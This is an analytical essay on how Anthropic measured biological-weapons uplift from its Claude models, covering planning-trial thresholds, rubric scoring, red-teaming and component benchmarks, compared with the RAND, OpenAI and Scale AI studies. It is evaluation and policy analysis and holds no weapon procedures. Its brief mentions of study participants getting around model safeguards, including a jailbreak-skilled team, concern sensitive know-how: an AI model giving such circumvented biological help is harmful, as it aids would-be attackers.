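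Anthropic may have kept the same thresholds because it derived them for a real-world trial and not for either rubric. But then it needs another reason to think that 2.8× on Deloitte's scale represents the same risk before and after the change, and it has not published one.

The same difficulty is greater in comparisons between developers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that existing evaluations define non-experts differently and use different threats, baselines, rubrics and decision rules. A 2.5× result from another company's trial could therefore mean something quite different from Anthropic's 2.53×.

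### What a full report would contain

Other fields deal with such problems partly through reporting standards, which list what a study must disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns full, half or no credit on each. Credit depends on how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still earn full marks if the developer described it fully.

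The first version covers benchmarks, which test a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues say that this version is not sufficient for uplift trials. Many of its criteria still apply to these trials, and an appendix gives preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who have run them. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Claude 4 trial as one example of a test that could provide valuable information but is less useful if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

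The table compares some of their requests with what Anthropic published about that trial. The last two rows come from the appendix.

| What McCaslin and colleagues ask for | What the Claude 4 card provides |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for each test, with a brief justification | The thresholds, with a reference to an unpublished threat analysis |
| Whether the developer set the thresholds before or after the test | Not stated |
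| Who wrote the rubric, their qualifications and how anyone checked it | Deloitte's name, but no qualifications or checks |
| How closely the graders agreed, preferably as a statistic | Not stated |
| A measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval | ± figures without a label |
| What the developer meant by "novice", and how it recruited participants | The names of two recruitment companies, but no definition |
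| What a study of this size can and cannot show | Not stated |

The February card does better on timing, since Anthropic says there that it pre-registered the 80% average. It does not say that it pre-registered the 2.8× and 5× figures, which it attributes to "further threat analysis". McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, developers must report whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Anthropic does not say in the February card where it recorded the 80% figure.

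Pre-registration matters here because Anthropic could judge the trial by several measures, including an average score, a gain in points and a multiple. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that best suits the decision it wants. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it chose the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 even though the multiple was under 2.8×. But if it publicly committed to one measure before a trial, outsiders could check for themselves.

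McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can earn credit for those by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in its report. Anthropic did part of this by sharing its complete assessment with outside testing partners, but the card contains no statement from any of them about the uplift thresholds or the rubric. Anthropic could have explained the ± figures in one sentence, without any such arrangement.

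A trial with enough people to give precise results is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues say in the appendix that small studies can still be valuable if developers do not overstate what they show. By that standard, Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 helped novices write better plans is reasonable, but the trial is weak evidence of whether the uplift was above or below 2.8×.

### Whether the thresholds are conservative

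Anthropic regards written trials as weak proxies for a real attempt, but says it gave them a threshold similar to the real-world one to be conservative. Anthropic seems to reason that a model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. If so, the trials would overstate real-world uplift, and a model that stayed under 2.8× in the trials would be safely under 2.8× in a real attempt.

The Frontier Model Forum notes in an issue brief that help with information may not be enough to meet the practical requirements of making a biological threat, such as access to laboratories and dangerous materials. If those requirements stop nearly everyone, a large improvement in planning could add very little danger.

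However, an obstacle that lowers everyone's chances does not necessarily lower the multiple. Suppose 10% of people with only the internet would write a workable plan, and 25% of people with a model would, an uplift of 2.5×. If only one in fifty of those with a workable plan could carry it out, the overall chances would be 0.2% and 0.5%. The danger would be far smaller, but the uplift would still be 2.5×. The real-world multiple would be smaller than the one on paper only if practical obstacles stopped a larger share of the workable plans written with a model than of those written without one.

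The model might also help people overcome those obstacles. If it doubled the share of people who could carry out a workable plan, the overall uplift in the same example would be 5×. A written trial cannot detect this effect because participants don't try to carry out their plans.

A rubric that adds up points can also understate a model's effect on a process in which every step has to work. If a process has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a model raises each chance to 60%, the average chance per step rises by a factor of only 1.2. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to about 8%, a factor of 2.5. Anthropic describes these processes as prone to failure, with bottlenecks along the way, which suggests that success may depend more on completing every step than on the total points earned.

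The trial conditions could also lower the result. Several practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said participants often use an AI system less than researchers expect. Most thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should be trained in using AI or already be familiar with it. Anthropic gave its participants no guidance on tools, and an attacker would have far longer than two days to learn. Many of the practitioners also considered purely paper-based tasks a "highly dubious" proxy for a realistic threat.

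Whether 2.8× is a cautious limit depends on how these effects balance out. Anthropic's probabilistic model may account for all of them, but nobody can judge that without seeing the model. The word "conservative" is easiest to justify for how Anthropic applied the threshold to Opus 4, since it did not treat a result just below the threshold as proof of safety.

In September 2025, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the trials showed AI could plausibly give a malicious non-expert better help than the internet does. The Opus 4 scores support this claim, which does not depend on where the threshold lies.

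## Expert judgment: critical failures and red-teaming

Deloitte's graders gave each plan a percentage score and noted its critical failures, the errors they judged would make it fail in the real world. Plans written with Claude scored higher on average than the others, but none was free of critical failures.

### No plan without a critical failure

Anthropic reports that no participant in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials produced a convincing plan without critical failures, whether or not they used the model. This includes the employee who scored 91%. Anthropic concluded that the model could still provide only limited uplift, although it was giving better advice on key steps and making fewer mistakes in the critical ones.

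In the Claude 4 trial, Anthropic also reported that "all participants hit critical failures", including the control group and both groups with Claude. Since no one wrote a workable plan, that criterion doesn't distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, or either model from the internet alone.

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and produced plans with "substantially fewer critical failures." The company charts the failures beside the scores but gives no counts in the text of either the system card or the September post. It also doesn't say whether the difference is larger than chance could explain in groups this small.

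Small groups also weaken the finding that everyone failed. If one novice in ten could write a workable plan with Opus 4, a group of nine would produce no workable plans about 39% of the time. Nine failures out of nine are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 28%. The trial is good evidence that most novices would fail, but it could easily miss a success rate of a few percent. A rate that low could still matter, because the CBRN-3 threshold concerns a very large number of people.

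### How a plan can score 91% and still fail

On a rubric with ten equally weighted steps, a plan with nine steps right and one badly wrong scores 90%, but it doesn't work if all ten are essential.

An average score can be much higher than the chance of complete success. Suppose a project has ten essential steps, each worth ten points. The steps are equally hard, and getting one right doesn't affect a participant's chance of getting another right. If the average score is 63%, the chance of getting any one step right is also 63%, but the chance of getting all ten right is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%.

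| Average score | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (control group) | 7.5 | About 1 in a million |
| 42% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.8 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 63% (Claude Opus 4) | 3.7 | About 1% |
| 80% (Anthropic's February threshold) | 2 | About 11% |
| 90% | 1 | About 35% |

In this example, going from 25% to 63% multiplies the score by about 2.5 and the chance of a complete plan by about 10,000, though that chance is still only 1%. The 2.53× uplift is a ratio of scores, so it does not mean that people with Opus 4 are two and a half times as likely to succeed. The relative change in their chance of success could be far greater.

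Gains near the top of the scale matter most. The 38-point gain from the control group to the Opus 4 group adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, while the 27-point gain from 63% to 90% adds 34. If this is even roughly true of real plans, a later model with a modestly higher average could be much more dangerous.

Real plans probably don't fit this calculation exactly, because their steps are not independent. Someone who gets one difficult step right is probably careful or well informed, and so more likely to get the next one right. Suppose half the participants have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have 36%. The average is still 63%, but the chance that a randomly chosen participant gets every step right rises from 1% to about 17%.

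Uneven difficulty can have the opposite effect. If participants have a 70% chance at nine of the steps and no chance at the tenth, the average is again 63%, but nobody completes the process. Anthropic expects such bottlenecks in many of the processes it worries about, so this case may be more realistic. The result also depends on the number of steps, and ten is an arbitrary choice. With a 63% chance at each independent step, the chance of completing all of them would be about 10% for five steps and about 1 in 10,000 for twenty.

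Readers can therefore infer little from an average score about how often people would succeed unless they also know how the errors were distributed. Anthropic has not published a table of how many participants failed at each step. Such a table, with the steps left unnamed, would help to distinguish a single step that everyone failed from mistakes scattered across many steps.

### A two-day plan and a persistent attacker

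The failures are evidence against the simplest version of the threat, in which a novice produces a working plan after two days with a model. The participants had no safeguards to get around and no need to hide what they were doing, and those in the Claude 4 groups also had a research tool. They still made errors that the graders thought would cause their plans to fail. After the first round, Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through key practical steps.

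The finding is much weaker evidence about someone who keeps working on a plan after a first attempt. Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with up to a year, but the company doesn't describe giving participants comments on a draft and letting them try again. A real attacker could revise the plan, ask someone else to check it, or work with people who understood different parts of it.

Suppose that, in the ten-step example, each round of checking finds and fixes half of the remaining errors. If each step starts with a 63% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right rises from 1% to 13% after one round, 38% after two and 62% after three. On that assumption, a first draft with three or four critical failures would not be very reassuring.

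People with only the internet can also revise their plans. If they too fix half their errors in each round, then starting from 25%, they reach about a 37% chance after three rounds, compared with 62% for the Opus 4 group. Revision would then make both groups more dangerous but shrink the model's advantage from a factor of 10,000 to less than two. The size of that advantage depends largely on whether the model helps people find mistakes as well as write first drafts, and a single two-day exercise doesn't measure the two separately.

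A novice working alone would probably fix fewer than half the errors each time. Someone who doesn't know which steps are wrong may change the correct ones, and a model that gave bad advice once may defend it when asked again. Practical work can expose mistakes that reading does not, but a failed attempt uses up time and materials and may not reveal its cause. The trials neither support nor rule out any particular rate of improvement.

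The label "critical" also calls for some caution, because it reflects what specialists expected to happen and nobody tried any of the plans. One grader might call a vague instruction a critical failure because a novice could not follow it, while another might assume the novice would look up the missing detail. Graders can also miss an error that would have become obvious in practice.

Anthropic has not published its definition of a critical failure for the acquisition plans or explained how graders settled doubtful cases. For a later trial on a different task, Anthropic says that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If the same is true of the acquisition plans, the claim that every plan failed depends on the graders having correctly identified at least one critical failure in each. That is fairly safe to assume for plans with many failures, but less so for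 the best plans, which matter most.

### Expert red-teaming

The trials measured what novices could do with Claude. Anthropic also arranged red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful assistance from a model and judge how useful it would be. For each of the three models, Deloitte staff with biosecurity expertise held extended conversations with Claude over three days. They tried various scenarios to find where the model's help would fail, using both helpful-only and standard versions.

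An expert can learn things from such a conversation that a novice's plan doesn't reveal, because the expert can recognise a wrong answer at once, ask a sharper question, and tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the first question was unclear. But the results are harder to apply to novices, because an expert may draw out good answers that a beginner wouldn't think to ask for, and wouldn't be misled by the bad ones. Red-teaming also has no control group, so it cannot produce an uplift multiple.

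Anthropic set no fixed threshold for these sessions. It asked the experts for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use. That question is closer to the decision Anthropic had to make than a rubric score is, and it lets the experts give more weight to a serious weakness than to several trivial strengths. But it also leaves them to judge what "meaningfully" means, and nobody can check the result against a limit set in advance.

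The Deloitte staff found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sometimes better than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), at providing accurate and relevant information, but that it still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic took the results to suggest that the model did not need ASL-3 protections. Some of its experts thought the model had too many critical failures for an end-to-end attempt to succeed, while others pointed to notable improvements in its knowledge of certain areas. They could both be right, since a model can improve at several steps and still fail at another.

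The red-teamers saw some improvement from Sonnet 4 in parts of the acquisition pathway, but not enough to increase harms. They judged it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. With Opus 4, they noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the pathway. Anthropic describes Opus 4's answers as more accurate and comprehensive in some areas but still poor in other key parts.

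That unevenness limits the danger only while the weak parts stay weak. If a novice has a 5% chance of completing one essential step, even perfect help with all the others cannot raise the overall chance above 5%. If someone can already do that step, or knows someone who can, it would not reduce the benefit of help with the others.

According to Anthropic, the errors of both Claude 4 models were still serious enough to stop "many actors" from succeeding in practice. In February it had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented success, without limiting the claim to "many actors". The later wording is less reassuring because it leaves open whether some people could have succeeded despite the errors. Anthropic doesn't comment on the change, which may be only a matter of drafting.

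Anthropic also does not report the experts' overall answer to its question for Opus 4. For Sonnet 4, it gives a conclusion about harm. For Opus 4, it reports the increased risk in certain parts and the remaining errors, but not whether the red-teamers thought a release under ASL-2 would have been acceptable.

Several of Anthropic's external red-teaming partners, whom it does not name, said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. The remark suggests that the change was visible to people who had not seen the trial scores. Anthropic does not describe the difference, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was in the model's biological knowledge, its persistence in long tasks or something else.

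These reports are hard to weigh without knowing how many people took part and how much they agreed. A similar difficulty remained after the 2025 models. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers accept Anthropic's conclusion about a later model and a different threshold, but object that it depends too heavily on subjective evaluations by a small number of experts.

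### Deloitte's several roles

The trials and the red-teaming appear to support each other. Novices with Opus 4 wrote better plans that still contained critical failures, and specialists who questioned Opus 4 found better answers that still contained critical errors. Sonnet 4 ranked lower in both. Agreement between two methods is usually reassuring because they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

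Both methods relied on Deloitte staff, so they could share the same errors. Deloitte also helped build the long-form virology tasks, which test the models without human participants, and its staff were among the specialists who advised Anthropic on how an attack might unfold. If Deloitte's specialists misjudged the difficulty of one step, both methods could make Claude look safer or more dangerous than it is.

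Using one firm does make it easier to compare models, because specialists who have tested an earlier model can say whether a new one is better, while separate teams might apply different standards. The shared role is therefore a smaller problem for the ranking of Opus 4 above Sonnet 4 than for the claim that a given error would stop an attacker. Few people have the necessary expertise, and Anthropic also has good reason to limit how many of them see the details.

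Epoch AI suggests that readers might put more trust in tests by third parties, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The two government institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic says it drew on their analysis when it chose the model's safeguards. Their tests gave Anthropic more evidence about the model but did not check Deloitte's scores for the plans. To check those, another team would have to mark the same plans without seeing the scores, and Anthropic has not reported that this was done.

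## Component tests run on the same models

Anthropic also ran component tests on the three models, in which the model answers questions or carries out tasks itself, without a novice. If the skills tested were together enough for a model to guide someone through a whole project, scores on the component tests and the planning trials should have risen together.

### Long-form virology tasks

The tests most like the planning trials are the long-form virology tasks, in which a model with search and biology software works through a series of connected problems. Anthropic built the February version with Deloitte and SecureBio. It has 13 subtasks, divided between designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, and a model must complete all of them accurately to succeed. Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models on two such tasks, each about a different biological agent, and a third partner, Signature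 Science, helped develop them.

A score below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% counts as ruling it in, and a score in between calls for more evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% under what Anthropic calls the most conservative scoring approach. If that is the share of subtasks the model got right, it completed about nine of the 13, but the card does not explain the calculation.

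Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the rule-in threshold, and 0.720 on the other. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 results increased its concern and that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold. But none of the published scores was below the lower, rule-out threshold, so Anthropic could not have ruled out ASL-3 for any of the three models on these tasks alone.

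The scores are hard to compare with each other. The results for the first task are labelled "max of 5" and those for the second "pass@5", and the card defines neither term. Usually, "max of 5" means the best score from five attempts, while "pass@5" means the chance that at least one attempt in five succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

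A result of 0.720 would then correspond to a 22% chance on a single attempt, and 0.635 to 18%. This conversion is rough because the published figures may average over subtasks of different difficulty. Still, both models would look much less reliable to someone who asked only once.

Five attempts help only a user who can tell which one is right. Anthropic makes this point about another test, which it uses for the higher CBRN-4 threshold and which consists of questions on the creative engineering of harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions, but scored 0.81 if graders took its best answer from 30 attempts. Anthropic considers the average more faithful because an adversary could not verify the answers. A novice with five attempts at a virology task would have the same problem. The generous scoring is easier to defend in a rule-out test, where overestimating a model is safer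 than underestimating it.

The February and May scores can't be compared directly either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69.7% is higher than both of Sonnet 4's results, yet Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both tasks. Anthropic must have changed the tasks, the scoring or both.

According to the May card, the improvement from one model to the next came mainly from the molecular sequence design part of the tasks, which is done at a computer, rather than from the laboratory protocols.

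### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, and its questions often include an image. The questions are meant to be practical ones that a web search would not answer, and many depend on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

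That average is low partly because of the format. Anthropic used the hardest version, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with five statements, an expert who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time.

In February Anthropic set the threshold at consistent expert-level performance across all subfields of virology, which no individual expert had shown. In May it used the simpler standard of matching the human average of 22.1%. All three models exceeded it. Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4 did worse.

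Anthropic therefore calls the VCT saturated. Epoch AI thinks this is probably a mistake, because the highest score it knew of in June 2025 was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic and Epoch AI seem to mean different things by "saturated". Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to show that a model is safely below a threshold, but they can still use it to compare how well models answer virology questions.

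### Knowledge questions and LAB-Bench

Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about specific steps in making biological weapons. In summer 2024 Anthropic collected answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with relevant doctorates. External experts mark the models' answers by hand. Anthropic considers the threshold reached if a model matches or exceeds the experts with doctorates on at least 27 questions.

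Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions. The February card also gives 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the May card gives 18 and describes the Claude 4 result as slightly lower than before. Anthropic does not explain why the Claude 3.7 Sonnet score changed. It could be due to a different snapshot, a new set of answers or another round of marking. One question makes no practical difference, because the 95% margin of error on a score of 17 is nearly six questions either way if the questions are treated as a random sample of those Deloitte might have written.

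The threshold also counts ties, while the published scores count only the questions on which a model did better than the experts. A model with 17 wins would need ten ties to reach 27, so counting the ties probably wouldn't change the verdict, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice test of biology research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic used the parts on reading figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning cloning work, and set the threshold at human level on all four. In February Anthropic declared the test saturated and stopped treating it as valid for ruling out ASL-3. But even Opus 4, in May, did not meet the threshold as written, because it matched or exceeded people on three parts but was well below them at reading figures.

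SecureBio also supplied a DNA synthesis screening test, which no model completed end to end.

The table sets the main results beside those of the planning trial, using Deloitte's updated rubric for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift.

| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, February | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 69.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
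| Long-form virology, May, task 1 ("max of 5") | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, May, task 2 ("pass@5") | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% (May) | Above | Above, but lower than 3.7 Sonnet | Above, and slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 or 18 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Lower than Sonnet 4 on three | Nearing human level on three | Human level or better on three |
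| Planning trial | 2.8× or less keeps risk acceptable | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |

### Whether the components add up

Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscored expert virologists on the VCT, yet every plan that novices wrote with it had critical failures. Expert-level answers to difficult laboratory questions were evidently not enough for a novice to produce a workable plan in two days.

The results on the weapons knowledge questions differed from the trial's in the other direction. Opus 4 did no better on the questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though novices gained far more from using Opus 4 in the trial. Either the questions are too noisy to show an improvement, or Opus 4 helped in some way they don't test, such as finding sources, keeping a long plan consistent or noticing that two steps conflict. The second explanation fits Anthropic's summary, which describes Opus 4's weapons knowledge as mixed but reports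 better tool use and better performance on long tasks.

Opus 4 came first, Sonnet 4 second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third in both the long-form tasks and the planning trial. This is weak evidence that long tasks are better proxies than short questions, perhaps because performance on them depends on something that short questions miss. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six by chance. Opus 4 is also generally more capable than Sonnet 4, and would probably come first on most demanding tests.

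Component scores are likely to mislead. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) expect language models to help most at the stages where the main obstacle is information, which are also the stages most existing tests measure. High scores on those tests are weak evidence about the physical stages, where a project may still fail. Anterola, Ball and colleagues also found the available evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold for biological risk.

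Component tests also start from correctly stated problems, whereas each stage of a real project starts from the results of the previous one, including any unnoticed mistakes. A test therefore estimates the chance of success after perfect earlier work, which may be much higher than the chance after a novice's work. In the knowledge questions, Anthropic treats the model's answers as those of an "uplifted novice", which assumes that a novice using the model would answer as well as the model does.

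*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five abilities separately: acquiring information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out physical work and recovering from failure. Anthropic's knowledge questions roughly cover acquiring information, the VCT covers troubleshooting, and the long-form tasks and the trial cover planning. None of them tests physical work or recovery from a real experimental failure.

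### Epoch AI's criticism and the case for trials with people

By Epoch AI's count, benchmarks with closed questions and automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values these benchmarks because they are the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison between developers and over time, and because readers can usually look at sample questions to see what a score means.

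Its main criticism of these tests is that models pass them so quickly. On most of the public biology benchmarks, AI systems mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them about two years later. This could mean that some amateurs are only now becoming able to make a biological weapon with AI, or that the benchmarks are much easier than the real work. The scores don't show which is right.

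Epoch AI gives the VCT more weight than the others because it is difficult and deals with practical virology. Epoch finds LAB-Bench less convincing. In the protocol questions, for example, a model has to find errors inserted into published protocols. Those errors may not resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Anthropic's case for trials with people starts from a similar doubt. In February 2025 it cautioned that results on expert-level tests might not carry over to the real world, because some routes to a weapon need specialised skill or tacit knowledge that standard biology benchmarks don't cover. In September it wrote that it needed to know more than how well a model "performs on a quiz". Anthropic argued for tests that involve real people, resemble the threat closely and compare the model with the internet. Its *Frontier threats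 red teaming for AI safety* had already proposed in July 2023 to measure repeatedly how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine.

This is a good answer to the complaint about benchmarks, because a trial with a control group can show whether a novice would have done just as well with a web browser, which a VCT score cannot. Anthropic's answer to Epoch AI's criticism of the trials is less complete. Anthropic accepts the limits of a written exercise, but has said much less about the complaint that outsiders cannot tell what the trials measure.

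The Claude 4 card gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without defining the term. Epoch AI finds it more natural to subtract one score from the other, but suggests that raw uplift could be the gain divided by the score with the model. Under this definition, an uplift of 5× always gives a raw uplift of 0.8. For example, if the control group scores 10% and the group with the model scores 50%, the gain is 40 points, and 40 ÷ 50 is 0.8. The two figures would then express the same threshold, which fits the card better than reading 0.8 as an average score or a gain of 80 points. Opus 4's raw uplift would be 38 ÷ 63, or about 0.60.

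Despite these criticisms, Epoch AI largely agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule out the danger. It thought the existing tests made it plausible that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but it did not consider them strong evidence.

The trials also lack a benchmark's main advantage, which is that other developers can easily repeat it. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but could not tell how well novices using o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

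## Other uplift experiments, on paper and in the laboratory

Only a few experiments, including Anthropic's planning trials, have compared people with and without access to a language model. Two written studies that used models from 2023 found little or no uplift, but a computer-based study published in 2026 found a great deal. In laboratory trials, where volunteers carry out harmless procedures, the effects so far have been small or too uncertain to measure.

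### Earlier written studies

RAND ran the first of the two written studies, using language models from summer 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play malicious groups and write full plans for a biological attack. The researchers wrote four scenarios and randomly assigned three teams to each. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A, and one also had LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the teams were not made up of novices.

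Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans individually, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational ratings and took the square root, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan rated 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 instead of the average, 5.

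The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The specialists rated none of the plans as satisfactory. Twelve teams is a small sample, but the result rules out a large benefit from these models. The team scores give a 95% interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even at the top of that range, the teams with a model would average 4.3, and a plan rated 4 on RAND's scale has multiple flaws.

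Refusals explain part of this result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B discussed attacks more readily, yet the teams using it averaged only 2.96. They lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers, and they may have accepted some false answers.

Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15, even though both teams had a model. These teams are the most like Anthropic's participants, but RAND had no similar team with only the internet, so the study provides very little evidence about uplift for novices. The third extra team was skilled at jailbreaking and scored highest, at 5.24. The researchers attribute that score to the team's careful reading of published research rather than to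 the model. The team's plan also did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI published its study of GPT-4 in the same month, January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person completed five separate research tasks rather than writing one long plan. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each on average.

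Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Someone who missed a basic step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. This makes the accuracy score a better guide to whether an answer would work than a rubric that simply adds up points.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it notes that accuracy would have passed the test if it had been the only measure. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. The biologists' larger gain may therefore be due to their expertise or to the lack of refusals,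 and the study cannot separate the two.

The table compares both studies with Anthropic's second round.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic, Claude 4 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two from summer 2023 | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Participants | 12 main teams of three with relevant experience | 50 biologists and 50 students | Novices in groups of 8–10 |
| Safeguards | On | Off for biologists, on for students | Off |
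| Task | Full attack plan | Five separate research tasks | Acquisition plan |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to five hours | Up to two days |
| Scoring | Feasibility from 1 to 9 | Accuracy, completeness and other measures | Percentage on Deloitte's rubric |
| Effect of a model | 0.22 points lower | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students | 2.53× with Opus 4, 1.70× with Sonnet 4 |

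Anthropic attributes the difference between RAND's result and its own to what it considered substantial improvement in the models between late 2023 and mid-2025. Mouton and colleagues had warned that their finding might not last. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, recruited novices and used a different scoring method, so it is impossible to tell from the two results how much of the difference comes from better models.

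OpenAI's study gives Anthropic's explanation some support. Its biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, yet they gained less than one point out of ten, so removing refusals from a 2023 model was not enough to produce a large uplift. However, those biologists already knew the field, and their version of GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools.

Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reached a more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Without a control group like the one in the 2024 study, such examples cannot show uplift.

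Few developers had disclosed trials of this kind by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's indicator from that month lists only Anthropic's Claude 4 round. It omits OpenAI's GPT-4 study and Meta's Llama 3 trial, perhaps because the Institute considered only newer models. Including them would bring the total to three companies out of seven.

### A computer-based study with several models

The largest written or computer-based uplift so far was reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the model condition could switch between several systems and compare their answers,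 as a real attacker might. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the study is mostly evidence about the other models.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.5 times as high. Neither ratio is comparable with Anthropic's 2.53×, which is a ratio of scores on a rubric that gives partial credit.

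Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the VCT, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. They also beat the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on a molecular biology test, 25.3% to 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, so these results do not show that novices with models would beat experts who also had them.

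The interval for the main result is narrower than those for Anthropic's trial, but the sample of 57 people is less varied than its size might suggest. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the results still depend on the habits of ten people, and some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and typically did one long coding task each.

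The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. This casts doubt on the assumption behind Anthropic's bioweapons knowledge questions that an "uplifted novice" would answer as well as the model. People do worse than the model when they ask it poor questions, reject good answers or pick the wrong answer from several. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better on these tasks.

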